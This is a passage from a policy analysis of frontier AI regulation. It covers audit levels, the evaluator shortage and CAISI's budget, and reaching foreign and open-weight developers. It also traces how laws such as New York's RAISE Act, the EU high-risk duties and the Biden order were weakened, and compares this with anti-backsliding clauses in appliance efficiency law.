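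At the first level, an auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor might repeat some of the company's tests and then confirm that the company followed its own release procedure. Illinois's annual audit looks closest to the second level, although the statute doesn't use these categories.

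An audit can be out of date within days because developers change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of everything that changes quickly. Automated monitoring can cover many more models at little extra cost, but interviewing engineers takes roughly the same time at every company.

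The fees are small for a large developer. A $1 million audit would cost the hypothetical developer 0.005% of its $20 billion turnover. Finding enough auditors is harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, has 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues expect that the field could grow quickly enough, partly by training academics, to provide broad coverage at the lower levels, but not to give every developer the most thorough audits. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do this auditing, so they know the field first-hand but also have an interest in its growth.

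A binding audit requirement creates demand for all these people on a fixed date. If too few are available, audits will probably be rushed or developers exempted. The European code's requirement for outside evaluation already depends partly on whether developers can find qualified evaluators. An optional scheme lets demand grow with supply, but evaluators may not hire and train people for customers that might never come. Illinois's requirement, passed in 2026 and starting in 2028, gives auditors a good reason to prepare.

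### How many releases can a regulator check?

A government that does its own testing needs the same scarce experts. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an agency's capacity limits how strong a compulsory evaluation can be.

CAISI, the American agency that the administration has renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues report that the British institute has £66 million in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission reported more than 125 staff at its AI Office in 2025, but their work also included research funding and industrial policy.

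A simple calculation shows what $10 million might buy. The assumptions are:

- An evaluation takes a team of eight people six weeks.
- Each evaluator works 44 weeks a year.
- Each evaluator costs $350,000 a year including overheads, the figure that the think tank IFP uses for CAISI's technical staff.
- The agency spends its whole budget on evaluators.

It could then employ 28 evaluators and complete 25 evaluations a year.

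| Scenario | Evaluations a year | Evaluators needed | Annual cost | Share that $10 million covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 developers, 6 releases each | 30 | 33 | $12 million | 83% |
| 10 developers, 6 releases each | 60 | 66 | $23 million | 42% |
| 10 developers, 12 weeks per evaluation | 60 | 131 | $46 million | 20% |
| 10 developers, 6-week evaluations, each release re-tested after two updates | 180 | 197 | $69 million | 14% |

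The second scenario is close to Epoch's forecast, in which roughly 60 new models a year cross the threshold between 2027 and 2030. When the number of developers doubles, the agency goes from checking most releases to checking fewer than half. Longer evaluations and repeated testing of updates reduce its coverage further.

Releases also tend to come in clusters, because developers respond to one another. With 28 evaluators, the agency can run three evaluations at a time. If five developers submit models in the same week, two of them wait six weeks for a team and get their results after twelve. If the rules let developers release after 60 days, as under the NSA bill, those two could do so before their tests finished.

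IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, including setting standards and studying foreign AI. This includes $13.7 million for monitoring AI development and running evaluations, before computing and support costs. The $13.7 million is only slightly more than the first scenario requires, so even a fully funded CAISI might not keep up if the number of developers doubled. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expects CAISI to need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

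A legislature can make the shortage of evaluators less dangerous by changing what happens when the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Developers would complain about the delay, which would put pressure on the government to hire more evaluators. The government could also delegate some evaluations to private assessors, as it does for security checks of cloud services used by federal agencies. The institute leans towards government assessment while there are so few labs, but accepts that a mix of government and private assessment may make sense as model versions and internal uses multiply.

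An incentive-based scheme has the same bottleneck. If a developer has to wait three months for the certificate that earns a tax credit, it may release the model without the certificate.

More staff would not be enough if nobody acted on their findings. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government blocked it in 2026, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the tests appear to have had little influence on the decision.

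### Security rules in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares seven American regimes that get companies to adopt security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that a regime needs four things: an overseer with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for companies that fall short. When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

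The four parts don't scale equally well. The hundredth company can read the same requirements as the first at no extra cost to the government, but someone still has to inspect that company. If a regime takes on more companies without hiring more staff, its verification will probably weaken first, even though its rules look as strict as before.

Mitch and colleagues use these lessons to sketch several regimes for protecting AI models from theft and misuse. They expect compulsory government standards to achieve the highest security and the broadest coverage, at the greatest cost to industry. They rank authorisation for federal contractors second, because developers can choose not to sell to the government and very strict standards might drive them away. They think industry-run certification would create even weaker incentives. These are judgements about schemes that don't exist yet, and they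 concern only security, not other AI risks.

The report also recommends matching requirements to each company's risk and ability to comply. Both of its government-run schemes sort developers into tiers. Tiers would help with the capacity problem, since a regulator could give its longest evaluations to a few models and accept a short automated test for the rest. But somebody has to assign each model to a tier before knowing how dangerous it is, and developers will argue for the lowest one.

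### When a release is worth more

Some of the time and money needed to meet a requirement hardly changes as models become more valuable. A developer needs about as long to write a release report for a model that earns $100 million as for one that earns $10 billion. An audit may have to become more thorough, but even several million dollars a year is little for a company that earns $10 billion from a model.

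The cost of delaying a release grows with the revenue the model would bring in, even if the evaluators do the same work. If a model would bring in $100 million a month, waiting six weeks for an evaluation postpones about $140 million of revenue, and some of it may go to competitors for good. For a model that would bring in $1 billion a month, the same wait postpones about $1.4 billion.

A binding requirement makes the developer and its waiting customers bear the losses from this delay. Taxpayers cover them if the requirement is incentive-based, because the reward has to grow with the value of the release.

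Evaluators also become more expensive, because they could work for the companies they evaluate. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 in its estimate and notes that senior researchers would have to earn more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told Congress that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

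Revenue from a levy on developers would grow with the industry. Brundage and colleagues mention a levy as one alternative to having companies pay their own auditors, and suggest that even a small one could support many more audits. At 0.1% of turnover, the hypothetical developer would pay $20 million a year, twice CAISI's current budget. But a levy is compulsory, so a government that relies entirely on incentives can't use one.

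### Reaching developers in other countries

A binding law can apply to companies based elsewhere if they want to sell in the country or state that passed it. California, New York and Illinois reportedly account for about 40% of the American AI market, so few developers could afford to leave all three. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based.

The size of a country's market limits how much its government can demand. Suppose complying with the country's rules costs a developer $50 million a year. The developer will comply if it earns $2 billion in profit there, but it may withdraw if it earns $20 million. A small country can avoid this problem by copying the requirements of a large one. The developer will already have written the documents and run the tests, so complying again costs very little.

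Rewards also influence a foreign developer only if it wants something the government controls. A credit against American income tax is worth little to a company that owes none, and a preference in federal contracts has no value to a Chinese developer that no agency would buy from. Protection from lawsuits matters only to a company that American victims could sue. The customer discount that Arbel proposes would reach more foreign developers, but it also depends on access to the American market. Small countries would also struggle to pay for rewards large enough to influence the biggest developers.

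If every country does its own checking, there probably won't be enough evaluators. In the first scenario above, an agency needs 33 people to evaluate 30 releases. If 20 countries did the same work separately, they would need 660 people, which is probably more than all the evaluators working today. If they accepted one another's results, 33 would be enough.

Some governments have begun to cooperate in this way. An international network of government bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Commission. All of them except the United States announced a joint evaluation of AI agents in July 2025. Brundage and colleagues also propose that several governments endorse and help run a body to oversee auditors. However, countries can reuse an evaluation only if they can see it, and ABC News reports that CAISI has stopped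 publishing its research. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that a common standard gives companies a single target for lobbying.

The largest gap is China, which isn't a member of the network. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Chinese law requires companies to store important data locally and get approval before sending it abroad, while American rules can block Chinese access to AI data and technology. An auditor would therefore struggle to inspect developers in both countries.

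### Open models and developers out of reach

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can test these models without the developer's cooperation, but only once everyone else has access too. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to NIST, CAISI had evaluated another open-weight Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April.

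Neither kind of requirement has much effect once people have downloaded a model. A regulator can order a developer to withdraw the model from its website, but not to delete the copies on other people's computers. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't report incidents it never sees. A reward doesn't help much either, because the developer can't recall the model even if it wants to.

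If a developer is inside the country, officials should check its model before the developer publishes the weights. A binding requirement is better for this than an optional scheme, because a single developer that declines to take part can make a dangerous model permanently available. If officials have too few evaluators to check every model, they should prioritize open-weight models over those that a company can still switch off.

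Even a binding law has no direct force over a foreign developer that neither sells nor owns anything in the country. The government can still regulate local businesses that host or use the developer's model. This would keep the model out of banks and hospitals but would do little to stop a criminal who runs it privately. Controls on advanced chips could slow the training of the next model but would not affect models already published.

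Reaching the developer itself would require an agreement with its government. Brundage and colleagues designed their fourth level of assurance partly for such agreements, so that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with basic safety and security standards. Audits at this level would involve tamper-evident records, tests of the chips and inspections at short notice. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered such audits infeasible with existing technology.

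## How binding requirements are weakened

Opponents can weaken a binding requirement even if it covers the right companies and carries a serious fine. They can get it changed before the governor signs the bill, delay its start date, have a higher level of government override it, or persuade a new president to revoke it. If it survives, they can still narrow it years later, when few people remember why it was adopted. AI law is too new to offer a good example of this late narrowing, but banking law offers one.

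### Before signature: SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test models that cost more than $100 million to train for dangers such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a model caused harm, the state attorney general could have sued. The bill divided the industry, Myrow reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models* (2024). Elon Musk defended it, while the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that companies selling a general-purpose technology couldn't know what the bill required of them. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Later bills focused on transparency and dropped liability for developers, partly because of that controversy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

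New York's legislature still passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included most uses inside the company, but not training or testing. By March 2026, the ban and many other provisions had been removed.

The first version in the table is New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as its sponsors introduced it, the second is the text that the Senate and Assembly passed, and the third is the final law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describe the final law in detail.

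| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibited | No rule |
| Annual outside audit | Required | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the cost of computing used in training | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
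| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Small models trained to imitate frontier models | Covered | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | Not covered |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including some near misses | 72 hours, including some near misses | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent; few near misses |
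| Summaries of risks from internal use | None | None | Every three months |
| Registration, and fees to fund the regulator | None | None | Required |
| Regulator's power to write further rules | None | None | Yes |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Legislators removed the act's audit requirement and whistleblower section before passing the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul obtained the other cuts afterwards. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes all the cuts to the 2026 amendments, but it compares those amendments with the bill as introduced rather than as passed.

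For a big developer, the first round of changes cut the maximum fine by as large a proportion as the second. Suppose the hypothetical developer with $50 million to gain from skipping a requirement has spent $2 billion on computing to train its frontier models. The original bill would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a first violation, just enough to cancel the gain if the chance of detection were 50%. The passed bill allowed $10 million, and the final law allows $1 million. For a developer that had spent less than $200 million, however, the passed bill raised the maximum.

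In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that Hochul's first proposal replaced the whole RAISE Act with California's law, almost word for word. AI companies had been suggesting that New York follow that law more closely. According to MultiState, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused.

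Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had proposed extending to 15 days, and obtained a new oversight office. A developer's safety plan must also describe in detail how the company handles risks, whereas California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. These provisions are stronger than California's, but California's law was itself a milder successor to a vetoed bill. Once California had accepted that compromise, companies could present it to other states as the reasonable standard.

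The final law also weakened incident reporting, which attracted less attention than the changes to the fines. The bill as passed required developers to report a stolen model, a critical failure of controls or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law mostly requires a report only after somebody has been hurt. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would have had a hard time arguing that it didn't need to report the attack on Hugging Face.

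### Before the start date: the Digital Omnibus

A legislature can also keep a duty in law but postpone it. The EU's AI Act classifies some systems as "high-risk" based on their use in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Their developers were supposed to meet duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline. It postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

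Settra (2026), in *The Framework Newsletter 4.28.2026*, noted that the European Parliament and the member states broadly agreed on the delay. The delay was fairly reasonable because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. It didn't change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier developers.

Delaying a requirement does harm beyond the lost months. Companies that prepared on time spent money that their slower competitors saved, so next time they may wait too. The delay also gives opponents more time to change the law before anyone has seen it work.

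Colorado replaced its 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems before the act ever applied. The legislature first postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built mainly around notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original act, but no court had ruled on either case. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it.

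### Federal preemption of state laws

Federal preemption could undo all the state frontier laws at once. Supporters first tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

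A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but the administration can pressure legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate about a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it then died in the Senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

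Congress could override state laws directly. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still have enforced their general laws and their rules on how people use AI after its release. FPF expects the clause would have most affected the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

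In exchange, the draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and the power to license auditors. It would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California can't set one, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies there with a short framework in general terms. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework anyone had introduced.

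Bullock still thought that passing the draft unchanged would do more harm than good, because courts would probably read the preemption clause broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that it was regulating only sales, but the Court found that the ban in practice regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state law about releasing chatbots might be struck down if companies could comply only by training their models differently. Some child-safety laws might be vulnerable for this reason. The clause would also have blocked any stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

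The preemption proposals became narrower after that. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from creating new duties only on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though these make up most of what the state frontier laws contain. Stan reported that a Senate draft in September would still have overridden state AI laws. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which AI and data centres weighed heavily for more than half of voters. By December, after Trahan's revision, none of the three main federal bills overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

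The industry argues for one national standard instead of differing state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said at a debate in December that conflicting definitions and duties are hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but that figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about productivity.

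The complaint about differing state laws is reasonable for most AI businesses. It is much weaker for frontier developers, which are few and rich and face three very similar state laws. A federal maximum would remove the differences between states that a federal minimum would leave, but it would also prevent states from responding when Congress doesn't. At the same debate, Fiefia objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

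### A new president: the Biden order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order required companies training models using more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their security and the results of their red-teaming. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to set up regular reporting, but it hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

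President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. He didn't need a vote in Congress or proof that the reports were useless or too expensive. If the Commerce Department had finished its regulation, the new administration would normally have had to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons a court would accept.

A reversal like this may have explanations other than industry influence. The 2024 Republican platform said the party would repeal the order, so Trump was keeping a campaign promise. A future president could revoke Trump's own order against state AI laws just as quickly.

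### After years in force: the bank threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets, including tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the threshold and argued that banks like his posed no risk to the financial system. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it relaxed many of those rules.

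Silicon Valley Bank then roughly tripled in size, to more than $200 billion by the end of 2021. In March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. The government's deposit insurer first estimated the cost of the failure at about $20 billion.

The Federal Reserve's review, published the next month, put much of the blame on the bank's managers. It also found that supervisors had been slow to see the bank's problems and hadn't acted forcefully enough on those they saw. But it concluded that the changes after 2018 had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could sell quickly. The review calculated that by December 2022 the bank would have been about 9% short of that requirement, which would have given supervisors a clear breach to act on three months before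 the collapse.

Defenders of the 2018 law can fairly reply that supervisors already had the power to intervene. Barney Frank, who co-wrote the original law, also came to support a higher threshold, although by 2018 he was a director of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

The case shows that a legislature can undo much of an AI law by changing one number. Raising the $500 million revenue threshold by the same factor of five would exempt every developer with revenue below $2.5 billion from the framework duty and, in Illinois, the audit. Supporters of the change could say it only relieved smaller companies, and several years might pass before an accident showed whether that was true. By then, the exempt companies might be much larger than expected.

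### How companies influence policy

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as industry influence that results in a policy that harms the public interest. This definition excludes harmful laws that companies didn't influence, as well as lobbying that fails or produces a better law.

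The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts they approached worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each interviewee a table of possible ways to influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

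| Channel | Interviews that identified it | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, meetings and formal comments |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing the researchers whom officials consult |
| Information management | 9 | Choosing what officials find out |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' admiration for successful companies |
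| Media capture | 7 | Influencing what journalists report |

Most of the interviewees worried more about rules being too weak or missing than about the classic form of regulatory capture, in which big companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Some pointed to Europe, where companies had tried to raise the AI Act's computing threshold and widen its exemption for open-source models.

The counts show what experts noticed and don't measure how well each method works. Offering a list of methods may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy already reflected capture, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring it captured while the debate continues.

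Agenda-setting fits what happened in New York well. Once companies had another law to recommend in place of the RAISE Act, they didn't have to defeat the bill. That probably made their request much easier for Governor Hochul to accept, because she could sign an AI safety law and still give them most of what they wanted. Information also matters more in AI than in many other industries, since the companies know far more than any legislator about what their unreleased models can do.

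### Lobbyists and election money

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Federal lobbying reports don't show how much a company spent on each bill, so no one can tell from them what it spent on a particular amendment, whereas election spending is easier to trace.

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to groups that hide their donors and to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The total includes money from both sides of the argument over regulation.

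Leading the Future, the largest network, wants a single national framework for AI. It reported raising $125 million in the second half of 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Public First, which Anthropic backs, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

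Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future began advertising against him the same week that Hochul sent back her rewrite of his bill. Bores lost in June 2026.

Money alone may not explain his defeat. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores. If both counts are right, the other network spent more than that supporting him.

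The November results were worse for the industry's side. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, although the group also backed dozens of winners who were already likely to win. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Public First also had mixed results.

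Election results don't fully measure influence, though. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't appear in spending records. Leading the Future still had $34 million in October and says it will continue in 2028.

### Telling repair from weakening

Some of these changes had good reasons. Hochul wrote that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and a developer could reasonably ask how a court would decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The final act also improved on the passed bill by covering disasters with fewer victims, requiring summaries of the risks from internal use, and making developers pay for their own supervision.

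Companies sometimes supported binding requirements, as when OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit law. But their support doesn't prove that a law is good, since a company may endorse a mild law to avoid a strict one.

One way to tell whether a change repairs a rule or weakens it is to check whether the new rule still prohibits something dangerous that the old one would have prohibited. If it does, and is also clearer or cheaper to follow, the change is a repair. The change is a weakening if the conduct has become legal or the penalty has become too small to matter.

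A developer might release a model without safeguards even though its own tests show that the model can help an amateur make a pathogen. The RAISE Act as first passed would almost certainly have made this illegal. Under the final version, the developer can comply if its framework is vague enough and it reports the test results truthfully. The amendments could have kept the ban on releases that pose an "unreasonable" risk and defined that word. Instead, they removed the ban, although they also created an office that could have written the definition.

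Bores told MultiState that New York's labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section protected. He seems to be right, because that law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if their employer has broken no rule. An engineer who warned about a dangerous model would therefore have much the same protection in New York with or without the section.

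| Change | Reason given | Does the law still deal with the same conduct? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act: ban on unreasonable risk removed | Too vague | No | Weakening |
| RAISE Act: fines cut by 90% | Closer to California's | Yes, but a large developer could ignore the fine | Weakening |
| RAISE Act: whistleblower section removed | Duplicates labour law | Mostly | Repair |
| Digital Omnibus: high-risk duties postponed | Standards not ready | Not until 2027 or 2028 | Repair, if the new dates hold |
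| Great American AI Act: state laws frozen | Conflicting state rules | Mostly, but states couldn't deal with new dangers | Partly both |
| Biden order revoked | Burden on innovation | No | Weakening |
| Bank threshold raised to $250 billion | Mid-sized banks posed little risk | Not for banks like Silicon Valley Bank | Weakening |

The test should also cover timing, because a good replacement may arrive too late. The Great American AI Act would have given developers up to a year after enactment to hire their first licensed auditor. If state laws lapsed on the day such an act passed, developers could spend months under neither set of rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked for the later FRONTIER Act to be changed so that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

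## Legal clauses that make weakening harder

A legislature can write protections against weakening into an AI law, but a later legislature can repeal them by majority vote, even if the law forbids its own repeal before, for example, 2040. American courts accept that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes this principle and argues against it.

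The law professors Posner and Vermeule wanted courts to drop this rule. They argued that legislatures already restrict their successors in other ways, for example by creating agencies. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) defended the rule against them in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, and it still stands. The rule has some benefit for supporters of AI safety laws, because without it a Congress friendly to the industry could ban state AI laws and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, describes the general trade-off that entrenchment makes the law more predictable but frustrates democratic majorities.

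A legislature can still bind the regulators it creates, because they have only the powers a statute gives them. It can also make weakening a requirement more expensive. In the 1980s, regulators promised favourable accounting rules to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, but Congress later abolished those rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but that the government had to pay the banks for breaking its promise.

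### Standards that a regulator can only tighten

An anti-backsliding clause lets a regulator tighten a standard but not loosen it. The federal appliance efficiency law has one of the best-tested examples. The law began in 1975 with labels and voluntary targets, and in 1978 Congress told the Department of Energy to set compulsory standards. The department missed its deadlines, then decided in 1983 that none of the nine priority products needed a standard. In 1987 Congress wrote the first standards into the statute, using a compromise between manufacturers and an environmental group. It also said that the department "may not prescribe any amended standard" that allows a product to use more energy or be less efficient.

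The main test of this clause concerned central air conditioners. In January 2001 the department published a rule that would raise their minimum efficiency rating from 10 to 13 in 2006. Under a new president, it postponed the rule's effective date, suspended it indefinitely, and in 2002 lowered the new minimum to 12. It also reinterpreted the clause as protecting a standard only after its effective date had passed and the department had finished any reconsideration.

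The Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) rejected all of this. The court held that the clause protects a standard from the day the department publishes it, even if manufacturers have years to comply. Otherwise the department could avoid the clause indefinitely by suspending or reconsidering each new standard. A standard of 12 would still have been stricter than the 10 that Congress had set, so the ruling protected the department's own improvements as well as the statutory minimum.

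### The attempted rollback of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the department announced 24 actions on energy and water standards as part of a drive to cut regulation. It argued that the clause protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute and doesn't cover products the department added to the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) notes that precedent, including the 2004 ruling, seems to conflict with some of this reasoning.

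The clause has held up fairly well against direct attack. By September 2026 the department had not finalised any of the 17 product standards it had proposed to rescind, according to Joanna Mauer of the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, quoted in The Western Journal's *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*. *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described the cutbacks as under consideration in November. The clause may not be the only reason, as The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances* reports that manufacturers who had already invested in efficient products feared a rollback would put them at a disadvantage.

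Opponents of the standards had more success when they bypassed the clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) reports that two of the department's rules took effect and deregulated whole categories of products. The department can do this by withdrawing a product's "covered" status under the law. Beveridge & Diamond's *Coalition of U.S. States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge* predicts that the department will argue in court that such a withdrawal isn't backsliding.

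Congress cancelled three recently tightened standards in 2025. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house and the president's signature strike down a new regulation. The regulator then can't issue substantially the same rule again unless Congress passes a new law. Federal law thus has a one-way clause that works against regulation, and Congress could use it to cancel a newly published AI safety rule.

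The government can also stop defending a standard. An appeals court upheld stricter rules for furnaces and commercial water heaters in November 2025, but the administration then changed its position. In June 2026 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the appeals court to reconsider. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the order as modest in form but consequential in substance. The department had already announced that it would not seek penalties under the water-heater standards for equipment made before October 2027.

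A clause also can't protect a standard that the regulator adopted improperly. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for several states that had challenged new standards for cooking appliances, because the department had issued them in 2024 without first letting the public comment. Regulators who hurry to finish an AI rule before an election could lose it in the same way.

### Stopping a standard from improving

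An anti-backsliding clause also doesn't require a regulator to tighten standards. In July 2026 the Department of Energy proposed new procedures for setting standards, in a press release titled *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026). The National Law Review's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that the required steps would bind the department when it tightens a standard but leave it more freedom when it deregulates. A stricter standard would also have to cut a product's energy use by 10% or save a very large fixed amount of energy over 30 years.

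The second Congressional Research Service report applied an earlier, lower threshold to 26 standards that the department revised between 2013 and 2017. That threshold would have stopped 14 of them, although those 14 accounted for only 8% of the energy saved.

An appliance standard that is never updated still saves some energy, but an AI requirement could become useless if it stayed the same while models improved. For example, a rule that developers must test for the cyberattacks of 2026 would not cover whatever else models learn to do by 2029. An AI law therefore needs a way to make the regulator update its requirements, as well as a ban on loosening them.

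Deadlines alone don't ensure timely reviews. Congress requires the energy department to review each standard about every six years, but in 2021 the department reported that 33 of its rules, roughly half the programme, were late.

### Making delay expensive

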